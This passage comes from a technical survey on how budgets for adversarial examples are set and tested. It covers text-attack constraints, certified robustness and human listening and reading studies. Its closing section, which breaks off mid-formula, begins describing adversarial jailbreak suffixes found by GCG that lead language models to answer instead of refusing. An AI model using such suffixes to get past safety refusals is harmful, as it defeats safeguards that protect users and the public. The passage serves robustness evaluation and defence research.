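| "The fery is now runing" | 2 | 2 | Kept |
| "The ferry is not now running" | 4 | 1 | Reversed |
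| "The boat is now operating" | 11 | 2 | Roughly kept |

No limit in either unit allows the harmless changes and excludes the reversals. A limit of one word allows both reversals and neither of the harmless changes. On CIFAR-10 images, by comparison, the original label mostly still applied under a limit of 8/255. Text budgets therefore tend to combine a count of changes with a check on meaning.

### What a text budget is meant to preserve

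In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted the limits on text attacks into four types. Their examples alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it | Typical automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" | Similarity between word or sentence vectors |
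| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" | A rule-based grammar checker |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "a 5umm3r's day", with further misspellings | Edit distance |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee" | A classifier trained to spot altered text |

A text can satisfy some of these constraints and break others. "A winter's day" is grammatical and differs from the original by one word, but it means something else.

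Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who distributes a pirated PDF doesn't need to hide the edits, because readers know the file is altered and don't mind. The semantic constraint, which requires edits to preserve meaning, is usually meant to keep the correct label the same, but it doesn't always do so. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, yet it may change the correct label if the task is to distinguish modern English from Early Modern English.

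### Counting characters and words

Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For strings s and t, a short recursion computes it:

d(s, t) = d(s′, t′) if s and t begin with the same character

d(s, t) = 1 + min{d(s′, t), d(s, t′), d(s′, t′)} otherwise

Here s′ and t′ are s and t without their first characters. The three terms in the minimum correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. When one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

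A small character budget allows typing errors but rules out most synonyms, since changing "film" to "movie" takes five edits. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers for up to three substitutions and tested them with one to six. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mostly tested one and two edits. Neither team based its limits on readers' judgements. In both studies, checking every permitted variant of a text soon became too slow as the limit rose.

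An evaluator can also restrict which edits are allowed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues let each character change only to a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. That rule excludes changing "now" to "not", because W and T are not adjacent. It allows "choose your reaction" to become "choose tour reaction", which flipped one classifier's classification of a film review.

A budget of replaced words works the same way at a larger scale. It limits the number of replacements but not their meaning, so changing "good" to "bad" uses as much of the budget as changing "good" to "fine". If the budget covers only replacements, it forbids adding "not" but still allows "now" to become "not". A limit set as a percentage of the text grows with its length. A 10% budget allows two changes in a 20-word sentence and 23 in a 230-word review, which could negate most of the review's sentences if well placed.

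Papers often report the share of words an attack changed without setting a limit on it, much as Carlini and Wagner reported decibels. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, changed 18.9% of the words in short film reviews, or about four words in a review of average length (20 words). This figure is an average over successful attacks, so it does not show how many would have worked under a cap of four words.

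### Listing the allowed substitutes

A synonym list restricts which words may enter the text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word up to eight substitutes, adapting the rules of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack. They chose the word's nearest neighbours among "counter-fitted" word vectors, lists of numbers adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Each neighbour also had to fall within a distance limit, and they used a language model to reject any that made the text much less likely.

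This budget forbids misspellings, insertions and deletions, but it lets the attacker replace every word at once. Jia and colleagues compare it to an L-infinity budget, which lets every pixel change a little. A cap on the number of replaced words is closer to an L0 budget, and an evaluator can impose both.

The distance limit is usually a minimum cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. TextFooler accepts substitutes with a similarity of at least 0.5, and in one review it changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". GeneticAttack requires at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.9 based on human ratings.

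Some papers state a maximum distance instead. For vectors of length 1, the conversion is

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity).

A Euclidean distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875. If the 0.5 is a squared distance, the similarity is 0.75, which matches the figure Morris and colleagues give for GeneticAttack. The ambiguity still matters because *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also allows up to eight counter-fitted neighbours "within distance 0.5".

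A synonym budget must also be defined relative to the original text. GeneticAttack looked up synonyms of the current word in the altered text, so repeated swaps could drift from the original meaning. Jia and colleagues required every substitute to be a neighbour of the original word. To see how far the meaning could drift without this rule, they grouped all words connected by a chain of neighbours. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

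### Scoring the whole sentence

The last common unit is a similarity score for the whole text. A neural sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the budget sets a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered versions. This allows any rewriting that meets the minimum, including insertions and changes in word order.

The thresholds vary widely. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) cites some attacks that require 0.5 and others that require 0.8 on the same encoder, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues chose 0.98, again from human ratings, but on an encoder built from the language model BERT. Different encoders score on different scales, so 0.98 on one is not necessarily stricter than 0.8 on another.

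Length also affects the score, because swapping one word shifts the vector of a long text less than that of a short one. A fixed threshold therefore allows more swaps in a long review. TextFooler reduces this effect by comparing only a 15-word window around each change. Audio SNR has the same problem when one paper measures it over the attacked window and another over the whole clip.

Morris and colleagues reran TextFooler with the stricter word and sentence thresholds and an added grammar checker. Against a BERT classifier, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp business reviews. On IMDB, dropping the grammar checker raised the success rate to 15.0%, dropping the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0%, and dropping the word threshold raised it to 87.1%. Most of the attack's original success therefore depended on substitutes that people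 would not accept as synonyms.

A looser budget can also make an attack look better than its rivals. TextFooler's developers had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack had the higher success rate, at 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones. However, it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

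### How many texts a budget contains

If a text has n words with s substitutes each, and at most m words may change, the number of possible texts, including the original, is

N = Σₖ₌₀ᵐ C(n, k) · sᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For a 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word and at most two changes, this gives

1 + 20 × 8 + 190 × 64 = 12,321.

If every word may change, each position has nine options, so there are 9²⁰ possible texts, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that classified a million texts per second would get through the smaller set in about 12 milliseconds and the larger one in about 385,000 years.

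Published counts depend heavily on which edits the rules allow. Under the keyboard rule of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, the largest set for a sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences, had 206 texts with one typo, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three. The formula gives exactly these numbers for 205 characters with one alternative each. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any character edit on a version of the same data, a single edit produced up to 33,742 texts. Jia and colleagues allowed every word to change, and the median IMDB review in their study had 10³¹ variants.

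An attack tries only a small part of the texts a budget allows, so it can miss some that the classifier gets wrong. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained a classifier against HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose substitutions. With up to three typos allowed, the classifier labelled 74.9% of SST sentences correctly under that attack. When they checked every text within the three-typo budget, the figure fell to 25.8%.

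### Certificates for synonym lists

A well-defined budget makes it possible to prove that no such text exists. For 12,321 variants, one can prove this by running the classifier on each one. For larger sets, Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of one value at a time.

A made-up classifier shows the steps. It reads "good film" and produces a score, which is positive for a favourable review. The list lets "good" become "fine" or "decent" and lets "film" become "movie", so there are six possible texts. The word vectors have two numbers each:

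| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| fine | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| decent | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| movie | 0.1 | 0.4 |

1. For each position in the text, find the smallest and largest value of each number among the permitted words. The first position has ranges of 1.4 to 2.0 and 0.2 to 0.6. The second has 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4. Each pair of ranges forms a box around the permitted words.
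2. Add the positions together, as this classifier does. The first total, a, lies between 1.5 and 2.2, and the second total, b, lies between 0.5 and 1.0.
3. Pass the ranges through the hidden layer, which computes a − b and b and replaces any negative result with zero. The smallest possible a − b is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the largest is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7. The range of b does not change.
4. Compute the score, which is 3 × (a − b) − b. Its lowest possible value is 3 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5.

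The lower bound is above zero, so the classifier must give all six texts a positive score. The bound certifies this without enumerating the texts.

The bound of 0.5 is pessimistic, since the lowest score that any of the six texts receives is 1.5, for "decent movie". IBP gives a lower number because its boxes also contain combinations that match no word, such as the low first number of "fine" with the high second number of "good". If the list also allowed "passable", with the vector (1.2, 0.2), the lower bound would fall to 3 × 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.1 and the certificate would fail, although all eight texts would still score at least 1.5. A failed certificate therefore does not show that an attack exists.

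In real networks, the ranges widen at every layer, and IBP proves almost nothing unless training keeps them narrow. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues could certify 0.1% of reviews for a normally trained convolutional network and 74.2% for the same kind of network trained to minimise the worst-case bound. Their strongest attack on the second network left 75.0% of reviews correctly classified, so the share that is actually robust is between 74.2% and 75.0%. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

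These boxes allow every word to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues wanted a certificate for at most δ substitutions, which a plain box cannot express. They take each text that differs from the original by one substitution and multiply its difference from the original by δ. The original and these scaled versions form the corners of a simplex that contains every text with up to δ substitutions. They pass each corner through the first layer, record the range of each output and continue with ordinary IBP.

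In the example with "passable" on the list, if one substitution is allowed, a − b ranges from 0.9 to 1.3 and b from 0.5 to 1.0, so the score is at least 1.7. Allowing two substitutions, which here means every word, lowers the bound to 0.4. That is still enough for a certificate, whereas the plain box's bound of −0.1 was not. On SST with up to three typos, a classifier trained with this method got 73.1% of sentences right under exhaustive checking, compared with 25.8% for one trained against HotFlip.

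Xie and Alanwar apply IBP to a newer class of architectures, state-space models such as Mamba, which read text of any length with a fixed amount of memory. They derive certificates that need no more computing resources for longer texts. They scale the synonym box by a factor ε between 0 and 1. Below 1, the box may leave out some or all of the listed substitutes, so only a certificate at ε = 1 is sure to cover the whole synonym budget.

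### Certificates for insertions and deletions

IBP needs a fixed number of positions, so the certificates above do not cover inserted or deleted words. Two methods published in 2025 do cover them, and both report a certified radius, the largest number of edits for which the proof holds on a given text.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure the budget in character edits. They calculate a constant G, the most that one edit can change the margin between the classifier's top label and any other label. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, the radius is 2, so one or two edits cannot change the label.

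On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the best model classified 74.8% of unaltered texts correctly. The method certified 38.8% of texts as robust to one edit and 13.9% as robust to two. Exhaustive checking showed that 62.1% were robust to one edit, so the method missed more than a third of the robust texts, but it ran about 3,000 times faster than exhaustive checking. The certificates apply to small convolutional networks and do not extend to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, partly because no single constant G bounds a transformer's response to an edit.

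*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) counts edits in words and can certify a transformer. It uses randomised smoothing, deleting words at random from many copies of a text, classifying what is left of each copy and taking a vote. An earlier smoothing method, *SAFER* (2020), substituted random synonyms, so it certified only against substitutions.

Deletion works because it often removes exactly the words that the attacker changed. Suppose that each word has a 90% chance of deletion and the attacker replaces r words. The chance that a copy loses all r of them is 0.9ʳ, and such a copy looks the same as one made from the original. If the correct label won a share μ of the votes on the original text, its share on the altered text is at least

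μ − (1 − 0.9ʳ).

With μ at 95% and two possible labels, five replacements leave at least 54% of the votes, still a majority. Six could leave only 48%, so the certified radius is five. The full proof also covers insertions and deletions, which reduce the vote by less in this example. Because μ is an estimate from 4,000 random copies, the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be classified. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore raise the deletion rate as texts get longer. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the rate for each range of lengths. The table compares AdaptDel+ with an earlier method that always deletes 90%.

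| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel+ | Mean radius, fixed rate | Mean radius, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five-star ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, positive or negative | 231 | 93.5% | 88.1% | 2.35 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin, spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 5.03 | 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 95.1% | 4.94 | 10.69 |

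(The paper's own comparison table labels the IMDB results as SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin results as Yelp. The labels here follow its later, more detailed results.)

The paper's headline claim, an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the number of texts covered, amounts to roughly five more word edits. A single edit already reaches about ten million texts, because any word in the vocabulary can go in any position. The mean radius is easier to interpret, at about 5% of a typical email in the spam task and just over 1% of an IMDB review.

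Whether a large radius is desirable depends on the task. An email advertising a product is still spam after twelve word changes, so a filter should give the same answer. But adding one "not" can change a short restaurant review from praise to complaint, and a certificate of radius one guarantees that the classifier's answer will stay the same. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning.

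### When the similarity model is fooled

The neural encoder that enforces a similarity threshold can also make mistakes, even though the threshold is supposed to deal with "not" directly. In one of Morris's examples, a classifier is given a sentence saying that two bearded men are sitting side by side and must decide whether a second sentence follows from it. The attack changes the second sentence from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switches from "follows" to "contradicts". The Universal Sentence Encoder gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, well above the usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, so an automatic evaluation would count the classifier's correct answer as a successful attack.

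Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, because it fools the model that checks the budget. A first-order example keeps the meaning, so it passes the check correctly, and it fools the classifier under test. A reported attack success rate can include both.

Morris tested how easily similarity models fail by replacing at least three words in a text with antonyms while keeping the similarity score above a threshold. A language model filtered out implausible wording. Morris ran this attack on 100 texts from each of three datasets and an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers for the same data, repeating both at many thresholds. At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack.

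Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be first-order. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment counts how often two different attacks succeed, not what share of an ordinary attack's results are invalid. Antonyms can also cancel out. One example changes "please those who love" certain films to "displease those who hate" them, which arguably does not reverse the meaning.

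The experiment gives better evidence for choosing between similarity models. Morris scored each model from 0 to 1 by how many first-order examples it admitted relative to second-order ones. The Universal Sentence Encoder beat BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Their scores were furthest apart at 0.721 and 0.575, and closest at 0.383 and 0.382. BERTScore had done better on two of three tests of telling paraphrases from near-misses, so accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs did not predict which model would withstand an attack.

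As Morris points out, edit distance has no second-order examples because a program computes it exactly. But it counts changing "now" to "not" as a single edit, even though that can change a sentence's meaning. An evaluator can limit both second-order examples and small edits that change meaning by requiring few changes, a synonym list tied to the original words and high sentence similarity, then having people read a sample of the texts that pass.

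## Testing a budget on listeners and readers

Listeners and readers can test whether a limit in decibels, edits or cosine similarity works as intended, but the result depends heavily on the question they are asked.

### What each question can show

| Design | What people do | What the answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in one clip | Say whether a single clip contains noise | Whether someone without the original would notice anything |
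| Same or different | Say whether two clips are identical | Whether a difference is audible |
| Picking the original | Choose the more natural of two clips | Whether a difference is audible, even to people who are unsure they heard one |
| ABX | Hear A and B, one of them altered, then say which of the two X repeats | Whether a difference is audible, even if neither clip sounds unnatural |
| Transcription | Write down the words | Whether the speech is still intelligible |
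| MUSHRA | Score several versions of a clip from 0 to 100 against the original | Which versions sound better |
| Meaning rating | Say how well a change preserves the meaning | Whether a text budget protects meaning |
| Naturalness rating | Say whether a clip or text seems altered | Whether it would arouse suspicion |

Qin and colleagues asked three of these questions about the same attacks. They compared their own masked perturbations, which louder sounds in the speech hide, with perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. Each person answered one type of question 20 times. The team excluded three people who gave wrong answers to questions with obvious answers.

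Some people report noise in an untouched clip, and some pick the original by luck. A simple model corrects for both by assuming that a person either hears the change or answers as if there were none:

share who heard it = (observed − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

The last two columns of the table apply this correction to the published figures.

| Answer counted | Baseline | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack | Heard Carlini and Wagner's | Heard masked |
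|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip contains noise" | 19% | 66% | 23% | 58% | 5% |
| Picked the original | 50% | 82% | 66% | 64% | 32% |
| "These clips differ" | 15% | 76% | 24% | 72% | 11% |

Masking made the perturbation much harder to hear on every question, but the share of people who noticed the masked perturbation ranges from 5% to 32%, depending on the question. Qin and colleagues describe 66% as only 16% better than guessing, yet under this model people heard a difference in about a third of comparisons. Asking people to pick the original may be the most sensitive test because someone who hears a faint difference still has to choose, but might call the clips identical if given that option. The masked attack was close to unnoticeable for people who heard one clip, but not for people who could compare it with the original.

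Listeners' answers also depend on the other clips in the test. When the team repeated the study with perturbations loud enough to survive room echoes, people reported noise in 6% of clean clips, down from 19%. The team attributes the drop to the obviously noisy clips making clean ones easier to recognise. People heard noise in all of the echo-resistant clips made without masking and in 83% of those made with it.

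Transcription tests a weaker claim than inaudibility. Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people transcribe clips through headphones in a soundproofed room. The word error rate was 12.59% for original speech and 12.61% for attacked speech, and nobody made out the hidden commands. The attack therefore left the words intelligible, but people can understand speech through audible noise.

The same team ran a MUSHRA test ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"). The hidden reference is an unlabelled copy of the original and the anchor is a deliberately poor version; both help to catch careless listeners. The team excluded anyone who scored the reference below 90, or the anchor above 90, more than 15% of the time. With nine sets of clips, two such mistakes were enough to exclude a listener, and 3 of the 30 were excluded.

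The anchor was an attack that ignored hearing thresholds. Attacks that used the thresholds scored significantly higher than the anchor but usually lower than the original. Listeners often scored them close to the original in only one of the nine sets, a recording of birdsong. The strictest setting, with no allowance above the thresholds, scored significantly higher than a 40 dB allowance but not significantly higher than a 20 dB one.

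These scores show that masking improves the sound, but they don't show that it makes the noise inaudible. Vadillo and Santana (2020) also note in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* that MUSHRA is mainly for audio of intermediate quality and that other tests exist for very small defects.

### Is −32 dB quiet enough?

Vadillo and Santana challenge the practice of accepting any perturbation whose relative loudness is below −32 dB, which they describe as a convention in research on speech attacks. That threshold is close to the average loudness of successful attacks in two papers discussed earlier, but those averages don't measure what listeners could hear.

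They attacked one-second recordings of single commands such as "yes" and "stop", using the same perturbation for every recording of a command. The usual measure, dB_x(δ), was below −32 dB for 89% to 99% of the attacked clips in each class except the one without speech.

In the preprint's study, 18 people each listened to 12 clips, named the command in each clip and rated how natural the clip sounded from 1 to 5. They named the wrong command for 13 of the 216 clips, 9 of which were clean, so the noise did not stop them understanding the words. But they gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5% of clean clips, compared with 33% of attacked clips.

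Each person then completed six ABX trials. The results depended on the average level of the original clip, measured here in decibels above one step of the 16-bit scale:

| Level of the original | Average sample size | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 dB | Under 316 steps | 35 of 36 (97.2%) | 85% to 99% |
| 50 to 70 dB | 316 to 3,162 steps | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 78% to 98% |
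| Above 70 dB | Over 3,162 steps | 20 of 36 (55.6%) | 38% to 72% |

Vadillo and Santana conclude that listeners cannot distinguish attacked from clean audio when the original is loud, but 36 answers are too few to establish that. The interval reaches 72%, which under the model above would mean people heard a difference in 44% of trials. The interval was also calculated as if the answers were independent, although only six people gave them.

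The same noise has a higher dB_x(δ) in a quieter clip, and the preprint groups its listening results by clip level instead of by dB_x(δ). Some of the quietest clips may therefore also have failed the −32 dB test.

Their alternative measurement gives a clearer reason to doubt the convention. It uses the average magnitude instead of the peak and measures the vocal and background parts of each clip separately. The vocal part is the continuous stretch containing 95% of the clip's energy, and the background is everything before and after it. Steady noise may be inaudible beneath a spoken word but obvious in the near-silence around it. By this measure, most clips exceeded −32 dB in the background, and about half exceeded −20 dB.

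A page of demonstration clips, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, gives scores by both methods:

| Usual measure | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| −25 dB | −9 dB |
| −30 dB | −13 dB |
| −32 dB | −7 dB |
| −35 dB | −8 dB |
| −40 dB | −19 dB |

In the third clip, the noise peaks at about 2.5% of the recording's peak, but its average magnitude is about 45% of the background's. The two measures also rank the clips differently. The −25 dB clip is the worst by the usual measure but scores better than the −32 dB clip by the proposed one. Another clip on the page reached −32 dB by the proposed measure only when it was at −50 dB by the usual one.

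Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022) raised the number of listeners to 36 in the journal version and again found the conventional metrics unreliable. Measuring the background separately is a clear improvement for short commands surrounded by silence. However, the preprint applies the −32 dB threshold to the new measure without finding the level at which listeners stop hearing the noise, so the threshold still lacks support.

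### Which audio metrics agree with listeners

A metric that works for comparing perturbations of one kind can be useless for comparing different kinds. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023) asked 30 students to rate 90 altered speech clips for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 1 to 7. A third of the clips had added random noise, a third had added environmental sounds such as wind or engines, and a third had changes to pitch or speed.

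The table gives Spearman correlations between each metric and the ratings. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. A useful norm should have a strongly negative correlation, since a larger change should receive a lower rating.

| Metric | Random noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch or speed | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
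| L-infinity norm | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| NISQA, a neural model of speech quality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Speech-regression score | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Both norms tracked the ratings closely for random noise but not for changes in pitch or speed. The low SNR figure for random noise is odd, because SNR and the L2 norm should give nearly opposite rankings unless the original clips differ greatly in loudness or length. The speech-regression score did best overall, but Duan and colleagues trained it on their own speech samples, so it may do worse on other recordings.

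On their scale, the top score of 7 meant that the speakers in the two clips sounded most alike. A listener could reasonably give a 7 to a voice with traffic behind it, because the voice has not changed. High ratings for environmental sounds are therefore poor evidence that nobody noticed the added sound.

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study. Two hundred volunteers listened on their own headphones to 18,000 pairs of original and altered ten-second music clips. At least five people rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a second task with 45,000 trials, people heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one that sounded closer to the original.

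SNR had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings and 0.26 with the choices. PEMO-Q, a metric built on a model of human hearing, had a correlation of 0.31 with the choices. The best existing metric compared clips using MERT, a neural network trained on music, and reached 0.35 with the ratings and 0.44 with the choices. The team then trained its own model, which reached 0.65 with the choices on test data.

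The alterations included noise, pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%, and this mix probably explains much of SNR's poor result. SNR compares recordings sample by sample, so a small speed change that few people would notice can score as badly as loud noise. The study is therefore good evidence against using SNR to compare a noise attack with a speed change, but weaker evidence on whether SNR can rank perturbations from the same noise attack.

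None of these alterations came from an attack optimised against a model, either. An attacker who minimises a metric can end up with sounds that the metric scores wrongly, so a metric that matches listeners' judgements on random alterations may no longer match them when it is used as a budget.

### What readers notice

Readers who see the original and altered texts side by side can always find the difference, so researchers instead ask readers whether the meaning has changed and whether the altered text seems suspicious.

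Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples of each attack on each dataset and collected ten ratings of each example through Mechanical Turk. Readers saw the original and altered texts with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". The team proposed an average of 4 ("Agree") as the passing score. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

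They avoided asking how "similar" the texts were, which is the wording in a ready-made Mechanical Turk form. Readers tend to call two texts similar when most of the words match, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. An attack can therefore score better when the question is vague.

After the team tightened TextFooler's thresholds to match readers' judgements, the average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB film reviews and from 3.37 to 4.18 on a set of shorter film reviews. On Yelp reviews it rose from 3.05 to 3.94, just short of the pass mark. The tighter thresholds also lowered attack success, as described earlier, by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets.

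Some texts can fail even when the average is 4. The readers also disagreed a lot. Even at the stricter threshold, only 5.6 of the ten readers on average chose the most common answer for a text.

In a separate test, readers saw one text at a time from the shorter film reviews and guessed whether a computer had altered it. They thought 57.0% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the originals were altered, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%. With the stricter thresholds, accuracy fell to 58.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

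Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked a similar question about nine word-level attacks. Their 378 participants read reviews of up to 50 words and suspected 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 61.5% of the texts attacked with TextFooler, close to the 57.0% that Morris and colleagues found with different readers.

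Participants also identified 45.3% of the changed words in texts they suspected. In another part of the study, where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.4%.

The questionnaire also asked whether each review was positive or negative. Participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 28.1% of attacked texts and 11.2% of original reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Dyrmishi and colleagues count the full 28.1% as cases where the attack changed how people understood the text.

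Readers agreed with the label on 87.5% of texts from the IGA attack, which searches for replacement words with an evolutionary algorithm, but on only 55.4% of those from BAE and CLARE. These two attacks blank out a word and use a language model to fill the gap. A word that fits the sentence may have the opposite meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good".

Readers found texts with more changed words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether they gave the original label. A cap on changed words can therefore make an attack less conspicuous without making the assumed label any more reliable.

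Dyrmishi and colleagues may have misread their grammar results because of how the question was worded. They report that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors, and that people saw fewer errors as more words were changed, although an automatic grammar checker found more. But the questionnaire asked whether a text *respects* the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that the reader saw no errors.

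If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, that would explain both puzzles. Readers would have suspected 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered grammatical. The same reversal would explain why BERTAttack seemed to have the fewest errors when readers saw its texts alone, but the most added errors when they also saw the originals. The paper's conclusion that grammar does not affect suspicion is therefore doubtful.

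### Comparing results across studies

Listeners detect faint noise more easily when they can compare a clip with the original, and readers need the original text to judge whether its meaning has changed. Schönherr and colleagues point out that the target of an audio attack would not normally have the original. A claim that an attack will escape notice therefore needs a test with clips or texts presented on their own, but a claim that a change is imperceptible needs a direct comparison with the original.

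Listening conditions also affect the result. Qin, Schönherr, Liu and their colleagues all used headphones, which reduce outside noise and probably make faint perturbations easier to hear. A limit that passes a test over a laptop speaker in a busy room may fail on headphones.

Sample sizes are hard to compare because studies count different things, and a study may have many participants but few ratings of each item, or the reverse. According to the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the original TextFooler paper used only two people for its human evaluation. In a two-choice listening test, 36 answers give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points when people are guessing. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 384 answers, and more if the same people answer repeatedly.

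No metric in these studies can entirely replace human judgment. Norms worked well for ranking random noise, and higher similarity thresholds improved readers' ratings of meaning. But signal-to-noise ratio worked poorly across different types of sound, and the number of changed words did not predict whether a text kept its label.

### Setting a threshold from ratings

The procedure below extends the one that Morris and colleagues used, with checks from the listening studies.

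1. **State the claim and the pass mark before collecting answers.** For example, listeners should hear a difference from the original in at most 20% of comparisons, or readers should on average agree that the meaning survives.
2. **Choose a question that matches the claim.** Decide whether people will have the original and, for audio, fix the playback volume and equipment.
3. **Run the actual attack at several limits.** Morris and colleagues made texts at minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and had readers rate 100 from each. An audio test should include both quiet and loud recordings.
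4. **Set one limit at a time if the budget has several.** Morris and colleagues first asked people whether one word could generally replace another without changing a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to fix the word threshold at 0.9, then varied the sentence threshold.
5. **Mix in unaltered items and some with obvious changes.** The unaltered items give the baseline, and the obvious ones identify people who are not paying attention.
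6. **Choose the loosest limit that passes with its margin of error included.** Check the results for quiet clips, short texts and other difficult groups separately, since an average can conceal failures.
7. **Test the chosen limit on new items, then rerun the attack under it.** Report the new success rate together with the ratings.

Suppose that an evaluator wants to set a minimum SNR for an audio attack and uses the 20% pass mark from step 1. In a test where people pick the original, 20% corresponds to 60% correct answers, because half of the remaining 80% will guess right. The evaluator collects 400 answers at each level, each from a different person. With invented results, the decision would look like this:

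| Minimum SNR | Correct answers | Top of the 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 78% | 82% | No |
| 35 dB | 63% | 68% | No |
| 40 dB | 54% | 59% | Yes |
| 45 dB | 51% | 56% | Yes |

The evaluator would set the limit at 40 dB. If only 36 people had answered at that level and 54% had been right, the confidence interval would have reached about 70%, which is too high to support the limit.

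## Setting a token limit for adversarial suffixes

The usual budget for automated jailbreaks is a token limit that is not based on human judgement. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, usually a word or part of a word. The attacker adds an adversarial suffix to an unchanged request. This suffix is a string of tokens that makes the model answer instead of refusing.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for adversarial suffixes with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG reached success rates of up to 84% with suffixes of only 20 tokens, even on models whose parameters the attacker could not see, such as GPT-3.5.

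The search has to fix the length of the suffix before it starts. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write it as

minimise −log p(y | x + s) over all suffixes s of m tokens,

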